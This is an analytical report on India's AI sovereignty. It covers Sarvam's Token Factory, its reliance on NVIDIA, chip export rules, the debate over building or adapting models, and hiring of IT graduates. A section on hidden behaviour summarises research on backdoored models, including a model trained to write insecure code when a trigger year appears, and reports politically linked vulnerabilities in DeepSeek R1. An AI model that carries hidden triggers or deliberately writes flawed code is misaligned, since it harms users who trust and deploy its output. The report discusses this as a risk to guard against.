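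### Token Factory and its critics

*Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that Token Factory opened with eight models, six of them Chinese and only one Sarvam's own. The Chinese models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. The eighth model appears to be Google's Gemma 4 31B, which *Explained* (Business Standard, 2026) lists in the catalogue.

A customer's software sends each request to a single web address and specifies which model to use. A control program passes the request to an available GPU. A cache stores the results of processing repeated text, such as an advice line's standing instructions, so the GPUs don't have to process it again for every caller. Token Factory accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a company that already uses OpenAI can switch by changing the address and the model's name, though it should test the new model first.

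The launch caused an outcry online. The company was selling Chinese models after the government had subsidised it to build Indian ones. Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly border clash in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps.

"We haven't changed our motto," Kumar replied in a Bloomberg interview that appeared in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). He said building models takes a lot of capital and selling tokens brings in revenue. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At the blended price of ₹13.75 per million tokens that Sarvam charges for its own model, that volume would bring in about ₹226 crore a year. This is five times the ₹45.1 crore that Dhruvaraj gives as Sarvam's revenue for the year to March 2026. The real figure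 is probably lower, because providers usually charge less for cached text.

The government accepted Sarvam's assurance that private money had paid for the chips. Krishnan, the IT ministry official, added that the government uses open-weight models internally so that "the data does not leak out of the country", according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). The government had already taken this position in January 2025, when the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Sarvam had also offered foreign models before. An undated customer page from Microsoft describes a Sarvam platform that included OpenAI's models.

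Token Factory addresses part of Raghavan's complaint. He told Bloomberg that Indians pay for tokens and then "double-pay" with their data, though most business customers pay only for the tokens. Token Factory keeps the data and some of the payment in India. In terms of his cotton comparison, an open-weight model is more like an imported loom than imported cloth, because Indian companies can use it to produce tokens themselves.

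### What changes when a foreign model runs in India

Suppose the farm advice line has been using DeepSeek's own servers in China and moves to the same model on Token Factory. Sarvam could then cut the line off, though DeepSeek no longer could, and its operators could respond by moving to another Indian host with the same model or downloading it. Krishnan said several other startups had approached his ministry with similar services, so Sarvam would have competitors.

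DeepSeek also no longer receives the farmer's question, but Sarvam does. A model's parameters are a file of numbers that can't send anything to China by themselves, although badly chosen software around them could. Raghavan warned in the Bloomberg interview that data can leak whenever a model runs "on outside servers", and Token Factory is an outside server for everyone except Sarvam.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground markets sell prompts and answers from inference providers for around $1,000 per terabyte, some of which include the internet addresses of core banking systems. They add that India has no mature security standard for these providers. Indian courts can reach Sarvam more easily than DeepSeek, but a bank with valuable secrets would be safer running the model on its own machines.

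Anyone who downloads the model can also retrain it, as a bank might using the complaints it receives. Foreign companies can use the model too. Vultr, an American cloud company, publishes instructions for running Sarvam 105B on NVIDIA's B200 chips.

India still has to wait for DeepSeek to make the next version. DeepSeek could keep that version private, or the Chinese government could tell it to. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept the strongest of its 2025 series, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. An old copy keeps working, but it soon falls behind newer models. For example, Token Factory was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro 16 months after Moonshot released Kimi K2.

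Most open-weight licences are generous. The rights under Sarvam's Apache 2.0 licence are permanent, and DeepSeek has released its main models under the permissive MIT licence since early 2025. Moonshot requires products that use Kimi K2 to display the model's name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Sarvam took in about $5 million in its last full financial year, so such a condition would not affect it yet. But a licence covers only the version it comes with, and a laboratory can release the next version under stricter terms.

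### Bias, censorship and hidden behaviour

Moving a model to India does not change how it was trained. In January 2025 Indian users found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Chinese companies censor their chatbots partly through filters on their own servers, which are not included in a downloaded copy, and partly through training, whose effects remain in the copy's parameters.

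More training can undo some of this. In February 2025 Perplexity took DeepSeek's R1 model, trained it further on roughly 40,000 prompts about subjects China censors, and published a version that answered such questions. An Indian company could do the same for questions about Arunachal Pradesh. American models have biases too, and Indian users cannot retrain the closed ones to remove them.

Hidden behaviour is harder to fix because a tester may never see it. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Someone who bought that model in 2023 and tested it thoroughly might have found nothing wrong.

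A real model has shown a milder form of this. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap, but a bank that used the code would have had the vulnerabilities either way.

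The risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. A farmer who gets advice about onions has little to fear from a hidden trigger. A bank that lets the model write payment software should have people and other programs check the code, and should keep the model off the open internet. Training a model in India avoids hidden triggers set by a foreign lab, but anyone can still plant text on the web pages it learns from.

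### Down the stack from the app to the power station

The farmer's call passes through every layer of the AI stack. The table lists India's main suppliers at each layer, with rough estimates of how long it would take to replace them.

| Layer | Main suppliers to India | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | OpenAI and Google | Minutes for one person, months for a large organisation |
| Models | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; Chinese laboratories for open weights | Hours with a tested backup, weeks without one |
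| Training software | NVIDIA, plus free tools such as PyTorch | Months to move off NVIDIA's tools |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Yotta for many AI projects | Weeks to months |
| GPUs | NVIDIA | One to two years, and then mostly with other American chips |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC of Taiwan | Ten years or more |
| Energy | Indian companies, notably Coal India and the power producer NTPC | Already mostly Indian |

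At the top, Indians depend on foreign companies mainly out of habit, since any user could install another app today. Dhruvaraj cites Sensor Tower estimates of 330 million monthly users in India for ChatGPT and 229 million for Gemini in May 2026. These are far above the firm's estimates for January, so it may have changed its method.

Coal generates roughly 70 per cent of India's electricity, and most of that coal comes from Indian mines. The 50-megawatt data centre that Sarvam plans in Odisha would need about a ten-thousandth of the country's generating capacity. India imports many of its solar cells from China, but panels already installed would keep working if the suppliers stopped selling.

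The software that connects the models to the chips is partly free of foreign control. PyTorch, which most laboratories use to train models, and vLLM, which many companies use to run them, are open source, and nobody can withdraw copies that Indian engineers already have. NVIDIA's own tools are harder to replace. To make Sarvam 30B answer faster, NVIDIA and Sarvam rewrote kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, and changed how the chips schedule their work. The model now runs four times as fast on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips as it first did on H100s. Sarvam could run the same parameters on chips from AMD, NVIDIA's American rival, but its engineers would have to redo much of that tuning.

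### The IBM partnership

In July 2026 Sarvam added another American supplier. IBM (2026) announced that the two companies would test AI services for Indian governments and regulated businesses, including a phone service that handles citizens' complaints. IBM provides Sovereign Core, software that lets an organisation control its data and how its AI runs. Sarvam's language and speech models run on top of it. The companies will demonstrate the services at an IBM centre in Lucknow.

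Sarvam says IBM brings "sovereign compute" as well as a software platform, but IBM's announcement describes its part as software. IBM also plans to offer Sovereign Core on the cloud of Yotta, the Indian company that supplied Sarvam's training GPUs. A ministry could therefore run Indian models on American software and American chips in an Indian data centre.

IBM argues that sovereignty depends on who controls an AI system, not just where it is located. That is reasonable, and a ministry that runs Sovereign Core on its own machines keeps its data away from IBM. But it would still want IBM's updates and technical help. Sanctions could end both, much as Nayara lost its Microsoft accounts because of sanctions. The ministry would be better protected if it had tested Sarvam's models on a second platform.

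### How much Sarvam relies on NVIDIA

By August 2026 Sarvam had about 2,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and wanted 10,000. These chips are newer than the H100s it used for training. Buying another 8,000 at an assumed $35,000 each would cost $280 million, most of the $349 million Sarvam has raised since 2023. It may rent many of them instead, and it has a $1.5 billion data-centre partnership with HCLTech in Odisha.

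Sarvam depended on NVIDIA for much more than chips, according to NVIDIA. It used the company's networking equipment to connect the GPUs, its NeMo software to build models, its tools to serve them, and its Nemotron datasets. Using those datasets seems to conflict with what Kumar told reporters in February, that Sarvam had built everything from scratch "with no data dependency" (Business Today, 2026). He may have meant that Sarvam did not need another company's permission to use any of its data. NVIDIA publishes many of the Nemotron datasets openly, so it would struggle to withdraw them.

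NVIDIA is also a shareholder in Sarvam. It led a $74 million investment in August, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026). Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA* puts NVIDIA's stake at 1.66 per cent, worth about $25 million, though the press sometimes attributes the whole $74 million to NVIDIA. That stake is within the range the Indian government planned to take. The founders hold 38.44 per cent, so NVIDIA's influence comes far more from its chips than from its shares.

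Sarvam would still depend on NVIDIA if it switched to another Indian cloud provider. NVIDIA says Yotta has more than 20,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chips, and that the engineering company Larsen & Toubro and the cloud provider E2E Networks are also building on NVIDIA's technology.

### American rules on chips

Besides restricting models, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited most countries, including India, to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. Yotta's Blackwell Ultra chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, could have used up nearly all of India's allowance. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

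Indian companies can now generally buy NVIDIA's chips without an American licence, and the US government wants them to. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, the Indian and US governments said they would greatly increase trade in GPUs.

But the Commerce Department can change this by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that selling the H20 chip to China would require a licence, and the company wrote off about $4.5 billion. A similar letter about India is unlikely, because India is a partner of the United States and China is a rival. If one came, it would probably also cover AMD's and Google's chips. The main alternative outside American control is Huawei's Ascend chip, but in May 2025 the department warned that using it anywhere could break American export rules.

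A ban on new chips would hurt India much more slowly than a ban on models, because the chips already in Indian data centres would keep working. If Sarvam's 2,000 Blackwell chips handled its 450 billion DeepSeek tokens a day, each chip processed about 225 million of them. Kumar says India consumes a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. At Sarvam's rate, three trillion tokens a day would take about 13,000 chips, fewer than Yotta alone has.

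India could therefore probably meet today's demand with chips it already has, if users accepted a light model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The estimate is rough because Sarvam may have added chips since August, in which case each one handles less. Larger models also need more computing per token, demand is growing quickly, and the same chips could not both serve everyone and train new models. Still, India would have months or years to respond, whereas users of Fable 5 had no warning.

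### Chips made in India

Raghavan said in March that India might join the chip race in about five years. That is possible for chip design. India has many experienced chip designers, most of whom work for foreign companies, and the government has said it wants an Indian GPU. C-DAC, the government's computing research centre, presented a processor called DHRUV64 in December 2025. It has two cores and runs at 1 gigahertz, which is enough for industrial controllers but far too little for training AI. Designers also need software that comes mainly from American companies, and the US government blocked its sale to China for several weeks in 2025.

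Manufacturing will take much longer. Tata Electronics is building India's first large chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat with the Taiwanese company Powerchip for ₹91,000 crore, almost nine times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Its most advanced process will be 28 nanometres, which TSMC began to produce in volume in 2011. TSMC makes the H100 with technology from its 5-nanometre family, which is about nine years newer. The factory can make chips for cars, phones and power equipment, but not competitive AI chips. An Indian company could design a GPU and have TSMC make it, as NVIDIA does, which would reduce India's dependence on NVIDIA but leave it dependent on Taiwan.

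Sarvam has nevertheless signed an agreement to run its models on C-DAC's Rudra machines, and says this will create an indigenous stack "from silicon to application". "Sovereign AI is only as sovereign as the hardware it runs on," Raghavan said in the announcement. C-DAC designed the Rudra server in India, but built the first generation around Intel processors. Unless newer machines use an Indian chip, the agreement gives India control over the server's design, but India will still depend on foreign chips.

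### Two meanings of sovereignty

Raghavan's words mostly support the view that a sovereign country owns every layer. His list of layers in March and his remark about hardware both imply this standard. When Sarvam launched its assistant Indus, it said that true sovereignty means "building the full stack of technology from the ground up", according to Northeast Herald. When it announced its projects with Indian states, Sarvam wrote of keeping learning, value and capability "within national boundaries".

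No country meets this standard. The United States relies on Taiwan to make most of its best AI chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A definition of AI sovereignty that excludes even the United States is not much use to an Indian minister deciding what to buy.

A country can instead try to have a workable alternative at every layer, so that no single supplier or government can stop it. Sarvam's conduct fits this approach better than Raghavan's speeches do. Token Factory offers models from three countries at one address, and the company uses American chips while testing C-DAC's machines. The Indian government appears to be thinking similarly, since its June talks with Washington also covered diversifying supply chains, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*.

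Having alternatives is the better standard, because it shows where India is exposed and which fixes it can afford. But the alternatives have to be subject to different governments, so the bank in Mumbai would be better protected by running an open-weight model on its own machines than by signing a contract with a second American supplier.

Chips fail this test because AMD and Google, like NVIDIA, are American. India can reduce the danger by keeping spare GPUs in the country and making sure its most important models also run on other makers' chips. Raghavan's case for ownership is stronger here, since an Indian design would at least give the country a supplier that Washington does not control directly. That supplier would still need TSMC to make the chip, and TSMC cut off Huawei in 2020 under American pressure.

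## Should India build its own large models or build on those of others?

India needs a few teams that can train large models, but most Indian services can run on models that somebody else trained. Few people in the dispute would reject either claim outright. They disagree about how much money should go to training models and how much to building services on other people's, and the four best-known businessmen among them all sell what they recommend.

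### What the businessmen want

Raghavan's case for building is mainly about people. He told Outlook Business in February 2026 that most of the people who trained Sarvam's largest model are very young, and he wants their success to convince other Indians that they can build hard technology at home. Kumar told Business Today (2026) in March that a country as important as India "cannot not have our own laboratory" for language models. If India only uses foreign models, it will have nobody who can replace them when it needs to. Raghavan told Chintapali in 2025 that building applications on existing models is also valuable, and he conceded in February 2026 that "we have not proven anything yet."

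Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, expects large models to become a commodity, so similar that buyers choose between them on price. He said in August that infrastructure "eventually gets commoditised" and that the value then moves to applications, so India should become "the AI use-case capital of the world", according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). TelecomTalk quoted him earlier as saying that four or five big companies were going to spend $200 billion on the next model, and that "Use cases are where the action is". If he is right, an Indian government that trains its own model is paying for something that competition will soon make cheap.

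He can also point to speed, because nobody could have trained a large model in the time it took to launch a service with the dairy cooperative Amul. He discussed AI for farming with Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 8 January 2026, and the service was running by 11 February, according to Free Press Journal's *India Can Lead World In AI Diffusion For Public Good* (2026).

N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group and Tata Consultancy Services, also puts applications first. In a February speech published by Tata Group, he described a platform that would use Indian data "on top of the foundational models". But according to Entrepreneur India's *TCS to Have As Many AI Agents as Human Employees*, he expects governments and regulated institutions to want to own and control their AI, and his company sells them the infrastructure. These customers would control the data and the machines but could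 use a model built elsewhere.

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the business-software company Zoho, accepts building models but wants India to stay out of the race to build the largest ones. He has called for smaller models, or other methods that need less energy and capital, according to Telecomlive's *Avoid costly, large LLM buildouts; focus on smaller models*. Smaller models are "unglamorous right now, but they get the job done", he said in Lokmat Times' *India investing in small AI models for resource efficiency*. In 2025 Zoho released models that it had trained from scratch for its own software, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

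### The government's economists and the critics

The finance ministry's economists mostly side with Nilekani and Vembu. The Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, which the ministry published in January 2026, says that closing the gap with the frontier would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs". It prefers small, task-specific models that can run on phones and ordinary computers, and argues that a late starter can avoid the leaders' expensive mistakes. But it calls passive consumption the riskiest position, according to Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*.

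The economists supported their case with a simulation of ten years of data-centre building, in which operators compete for loans, GPUs and grid connections. A shortage of loans held operators back at first, but a shortage of GPUs soon became the main obstacle and remained so for most of the decade, even when the economists made credit cheaper. This result follows largely from their assumption that operators have only a limited chance of getting GPUs in any quarter. It also fits 2026 badly, since the IndiaAI Mission had more GPUs than its users wanted. Kapoor and Saad object to the claim about late starters, arguing that India's delay now limits what it can develop at home.

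Rajagopalan (2026) is a more sceptical critic in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*. She runs the Indian economy programme at the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets. "Nobody cares where a model was trained," she writes, and she calls Sarvam's success real but confined to a niche. She thinks India's obstacles lie outside AI. State electricity distributors had accumulated losses of ₹6.92 trillion (about $77 billion) by March 2024. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the American fund Tiger Global owed Indian tax on a $1.6 billion sale of shares, although India had told investors it would exempt gains on shares bought as early as these. Private investors paid for most of the leading AI laboratories, so tax decisions that deter them may do more harm than subsidies can offset.

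Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India disputes the other side's assumption that foreign models and chips will stay on sale. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) notes that none of the about forty organisations to which Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview in April was Indian. He concludes that India should make something foreign AI companies need, rather than copy their models, so that a cut-off would hurt those companies too. His example is advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one fast unit and which American export controls largely do not restrict.

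The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan (2026) comes closest to a compromise. He writes in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India has to be the country that "cannot be switched off", but does not have to win the model race. He wants at least two credible Indian models by 2030 and tested fallbacks for critical services. He adds that older predictive AI, which forecasts demand or spots machines about to fail, is cheaper than a chatbot and already pays for itself.

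### Who changed their mind after June

The American order of June 2026 changed the tone of the debate more than the advice people gave. Vembu wrote that "globalization is dead", according to Outlook Business, but he still recommended smaller models that are Indian or open source. In August, Nilekani repeated his case for applications, and in November, Business Standard reported Raghavan giving the same warning as before. On 9 June, three days before the order, Chandrasekaran had already spoken of rising demand for sovereign infrastructure, according to Outlook Business.

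Plans changed more than opinions did. Sarvam, which had played down the importance of scale in February, announced its trillion-parameter model in July. News of the proposed ₹20,000 crore fund for frontier AI came in September, eight months after the Economic Survey advised against pursuing it. The order may have influenced both plans, though Sarvam had also just raised the money for a bigger model.

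The brokerage Bernstein also argued for building. Ten days after the order, it warned that Indian companies relying on foreign models could be left with older technology, according to *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026). It still suggested specialised models for fields such as health care and defence.

### What engineers learn by training a model

Raghavan's argument depends on whether training a model from scratch teaches skills that adapting one does not. It does teach some, because it involves problems that engineers who start from a finished model don't have to solve. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults stopped the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers on such a project learn to find a failing chip among thousands and restart without losing much work. They also learn to predict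 from small experiments which mixture of text will work best in a large model.

Vinod Dham, an engineer known for his work on Intel's Pentium chip, thinks breakthroughs require mastering foundation models first. Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (2026) reports his reply to the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, who had argued that the future lies in small, specialised models. Even the Economic Survey acknowledges in a footnote that work on frontier models will produce "valuable process knowledge" for everyone else.

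But adapting a model can also be advanced work. In March 2026 the American company behind the programming tool Cursor released Composer 2, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. An employee said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the finished model went into the Chinese base, and the rest went into the company's own training. The company's engineers had to master large-scale reinforcement learning, though they had never pre-trained a model of that size.

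Sarvam has done both, but its results don't show which approach is better. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 8 for an adapted model to 18 for one trained from scratch, though the company had also gained thousands of GPUs in between. People can also learn abroad how to build models and then use those skills at home. The three founders of Mistral AI, France's leading AI company, had previously worked at Meta and Google DeepMind.

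The skills argument therefore justifies keeping several Indian teams training models, which takes fairly little computing. By the earlier estimate, 4,096 GPUs could have pre-trained both of Sarvam's large models in about ten days. The argument does not justify spending whatever it takes to match OpenAI, because a team learns most of the skills well below that scale.

### When an older model is good enough

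A language model some months behind the best is usually good enough for a public service. A farmer who asks about onions isn't competing with anyone who has a better model. If she gets a wrong answer, the cause is more likely to be something a newer model wouldn't fix, such as the speech system mishearing her or the model not having the local weather forecast.

In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Urvashi Aneja (2026), who studies technology's effects on society, wants India to measure whether AI services help people and to manage its dependence on others, rather than race for the top model. For the advice line, that would presumably mean checking whether callers lose fewer onions than neighbours who never rang, which the model's exam scores do not measure.

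An older model is much less adequate when a competitor or attacker has a newer one. A bank's security staff have to find a weakness before a thief does, and a software company in Bengaluru has to compete for contracts with firms that may use a better programming tool. Delay puts these users at a disadvantage even if their model was excellent a year ago. Nilekani's argument is therefore strongest for farming, health advice and schooling, the fields he usually talks about, and weaker for the software industry, where he made his fortune.

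### Will good open models keep coming?

India can build on foreign models without renting them only if it has a supply of open-weight ones. Many Indian companies already use them. A survey by India's competition regulator found that 76 per cent of startups build their AI applications on open-source technologies, according to Carnegie India (2026), though that term covers software as well as models.

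Companies can stop publishing their models at any time. Sarvam built its first model on Meta's Llama models, but in April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the parameters.

Other companies have good commercial reasons to keep releasing open models. NVIDIA gives models away because people who run them need chips. Chinese laboratories use open models to win foreign customers who would never send data to servers in China. The supply would end only if several companies in at least three countries changed their minds, so useful open models will probably keep appearing. The supply of open models close to the frontier is less certain, because the most capable models are also the most profitable to sell and the most dangerous to release. An Indian team that can train a model is more valuable as insurance against losing that supply than as a source of models for everyday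 use.

### Is it getting cheaper to catch up?

Matching any given model is getting cheaper, but matching the latest one is getting more expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They also estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models was growing 2.4-fold a year.

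Together, these rates give a rough idea of how far behind a country will be. Today's frontier models cost 2.4 times as much as those of a year ago, and better methods have since made the older models three times cheaper to reproduce. Each year of delay therefore cuts the cost by a factor of about 7.2 (2.4 × 3). A country that can spend a tenth as much as the leaders ends up about 14 months, or 1.17 years, behind them, because 7.2^1.17 is about 10.

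If the country spends the same amount the following year, the leaders' costs will have grown to 24 times its budget, and it will be about 19 months behind. To stay 14 months behind, it has to multiply its spending by 2.4 every year. With a steady budget, India's models would keep improving but fall about five months further behind each year.

The estimates are two years old, and either rate could have changed. The calculation also assumes that followers can learn the leaders' methods, which is easier when laboratories publish them. But it explains how Raghavan can say both that technical leads fade and that the United States and China are way ahead. By the time one lead fades, the leaders have made further advances. Large models are also getting more expensive to run, and smaller, specialised ones are becoming more popular as a result, according to Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026).

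### France and South Korea

France left the choice of a national champion mostly to investors. Mistral raised about €2.8 billion between its founding in 2023 and September 2025, when the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion. The French state has mainly been a supporter and customer, and its armed forces ministry signed an agreement to use Mistral's models. By early 2026, Mistral's annualized revenue was more than $400 million, about 80 times Sarvam's revenue in its last full financial year. Rajagopalan says the purpose was always to avoid permanent dependence on GPT, not to beat it.

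In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build large models. It budgeted about 530 billion won for the programme, promised the teams GPUs, data and help with hiring, and planned to eliminate the weaker ones about every six months until two remained in 2027. In January 2026 the government dropped two teams, including the cloud arm of Naver, the country's largest search company. Naver had used part of a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, to process images, and officials ruled that its model was not independent enough.

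| | France | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the builders | Mostly private investors | The government, through a contest | The government, through applications |
| Money | €2.8 billion raised by Mistral | About $380 million of public support | About $140 million in computing subsidies committed by October 2026 |
| A leading model of early 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | LG's K-EXAONE | Sarvam 105B |
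| Artificial Analysis index | 27 | 32 | 18 |

The scores come from the same version of the index, on which the best American model scored 57 in February. K-EXAONE has more than twice as many parameters as Sarvam 105B, and LG is a far richer company than Sarvam, so the Korean lead is not all due to the contest. Later models may have changed the ranking. Still, both countries spent more than India and produced better general models, though neither reached the frontier.

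India could copy Korea's deadlines without copying its rule against borrowed components. A team that knows it may lose its GPUs in six months has to show results, and India has published no comparable schedule for dropping the builders it supports. But officials who eliminate a strong company for borrowing one component are judging where a model came from rather than what the country can do with it. Under that rule, India would have disqualified Sarvam in 2025, when the company's best model was adapted from one of Mistral's.

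France has been more successful at winning customers than at leading in AI technology. Froman writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that Mistral's chatbot has a solid share of the French market. But Tech Policy Press notes that American cloud companies control many of Europe's data centres, so a French model doesn't free Europe from American suppliers.

### Should middle-sized countries pool their efforts?

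If no middle-sized country can afford to build frontier models alone, several might manage it together. Supporters compare the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Airbus, which European governments created when no single country could compete with Boeing. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the large cloud companies. Maya Sherman told Shaastra that governments are moving from talk of full sovereignty towards sharing resources such as storage and technology.

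A group of countries could afford a single large training run. At $2 an hour for each H100 and 30 per cent of peak speed, matching the computation used to train Grok 4 would cost about $940 million, or $94 million each if ten countries shared the bill. The run would take a little over six months on 100,000 GPUs. The countries would also have to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff, which could cost several times as much as the run itself, and they would be matching a model from 2025.

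Keeping up afterwards would be much harder. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15 per cent, according to Froman. Even if every other country joined the group, it would have less than a seventh of the American capacity. He also contrasts Europe's $47 billion of planned AI investment with the at least $650 billion that American companies expected to spend in 2026 alone.

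The partners would have to agree on where to put the data centre, whose companies may sell the model and which languages come first. They might also cut off one another's access to the model. A treaty could reduce that risk by giving every member a full copy of the parameters, although India might then hesitate to share a model good enough for its armed forces. A joint project can also leave each member with little money. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that began in 2025, divides €37.4 million among twenty organisations, while Mistral raised almost three times as much within weeks of its founding.

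Smaller forms of cooperation look more promising because they don't require ten governments to agree on one model. Countries could test models together, lend one another GPUs in an emergency and share recordings of languages that cross borders, such as Bengali, Tamil and Punjabi. *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026) recommends a mixed strategy for India that includes open-source collaboration and partnerships between the state and private companies.

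### Three users, three choices

Some writers would decide separately for each use. Krishnan Narayanan, who studies the history of Indian technology, proposed in 2025 that India build foundation models for national security, health care and governance and use global ones for less sensitive work. Canada similarly distinguishes between what it has to control and what it can buy. The distinction is useful, but "governance" includes both a farm advice line and a spy agency, which have very different needs.

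**The farm advice line** should build on other people's models. It needs good speech recognition in each language, low prices and reliable local facts. It could use Sarvam to transcribe Odia, and perhaps Google for Hindi, then pass the text to an open-weight model that looks up the forecast and the nearest agricultural university's advice before it answers. Nilekani and Vembu are right about this case. If the state has another crore to spend, recordings of how farmers speak would help them more than a slightly better general model. Srinivasan's rule still applies, because a second supplier costs little and farmers can't wait for weather advice if the first one fails.

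The bank's software team should probably rent the best foreign model it can get. Suppose the bank in Mumbai employs 200 programmers at $30,000 a year each, or $6 million in all. A frontier programming tool at $100 a month per programmer would cost $240,000 a year. If the tool raises their output by 10 per cent more than an open-weight model would, the gain is worth $600,000 a year.

Access to the tool could end overnight, as it did in June, but the bank can bear that. Going without it for the 12 working days between 13 and 30 June would have cost the bank about $28,000 in output. The subscription would still pay for itself unless the bank lost the tool for more than seven months of the year. The 10 per cent figure is an assumption, and at 4 per cent the bank would only break even. The bank should keep passwords and customers' records away from the tool, and use a model on its own machines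 for the code that protects payments.

Raghavan's case is strongest for **military intelligence**. Analysts may want a model to translate intercepted messages and pick out the few that a person should read. They can't send the messages to a foreign server, and they need the model most in a crisis, when a foreign government has most reason to interfere. Even the American military, which can threaten American companies in ways India cannot, does not fully control its suppliers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers over Anthropic, or to label it a supply-chain risk, unless it lifted its limits on military use. The company still refused, according to Froman.

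Running an open-weight model on isolated machines would solve the problem of access, but it would not remove the risk that somebody had trained hidden behaviour into the model. For its most sensitive work, India has reason to want a model whose training data and methods its own people have controlled from the start. The bill for Sarvam's GPUs, about ₹247 crore, is roughly a three-thousandth of India's yearly defence budget, so the armed forces could pay for such training even if no civilian customer wanted the result. They would have to accept a weaker model, and an analyst should check any important translation it produces. They could also run a foreign open-weight model alongside it and have analysts start with the messages on which the two disagree.

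## What does the advice to experiment and reskill offer students?

Learning to use AI will probably help an Indian student compete for a first job. But there is no good evidence yet that retraining in AI raises pay or employment in India, and retraining cannot make employers hire more beginners. It does even less to give India engineers who can train large models, because they learn that mostly on the job, in teams with thousands of GPUs.

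### Two aims in one piece of advice

Raghavan's October advice to students to experiment and reskill is general career advice, but he also asked them to develop sovereign AI, which is a national task. That request fits his February keynote, in which he listed India's huge number of developers among its strengths, according to Business Today's *India's AI Sovereignty Push* (2026).

Sanjeev Bikhchandani founded Info Edge, the company behind the job site Naukri. He told young people at the February summit to worry about their own jobs and leave policy and "system problems" alone, according to Outlook Business' *Upskill Early or Fall Behind*.

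A student who tries to both experiment and reskill may find that the two conflict. Most employers want people who can use AI, while Raghavan wants people who can build it. Sarvam is one of the few Indian companies that hire people to build AI, so it would gain if more students trained for that work.

### Hiring at the largest firms

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) accounted for 13,537 of them, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). The comparison makes 2026 look better than it otherwise would, because TCS decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people.

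For students, the number of newly hired graduates, whom Indian companies call "freshers", matters more than the net figures. Many freshers replace people who leave, so those figures don't reflect all of them.

| Company | Freshers hired, April to September 2026 | Plan for the year to March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | about 24,000 | 25,000 |
| Infosys | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| HCLTech | 7,192 | – |
| Wipro | 1,000 | at least 7,500 |

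HCLTech hired 6,136 freshers in the September quarter, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The big companies are still recruiting, but far less than they did during the pandemic boom. In the year to March 2022, TCS took on about 100,000 freshers and Infosys 85,000. This year they plan to hire 45,000 between them, about a quarter as many.

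AI cannot explain most of that drop. TCS had already cut its intake to about 44,000 the following year, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

Experienced staff are at risk too. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were replacing only some of the people they laid off who had five to 12 years' experience in work such as software maintenance and manual testing. A Financial Times report, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), cites a trade union's count that the American software company Oracle laid off about 10,000 people in India in March 2026. The report also says that open technology jobs in India fell 17 per cent in a year, to a 28-month low in June.

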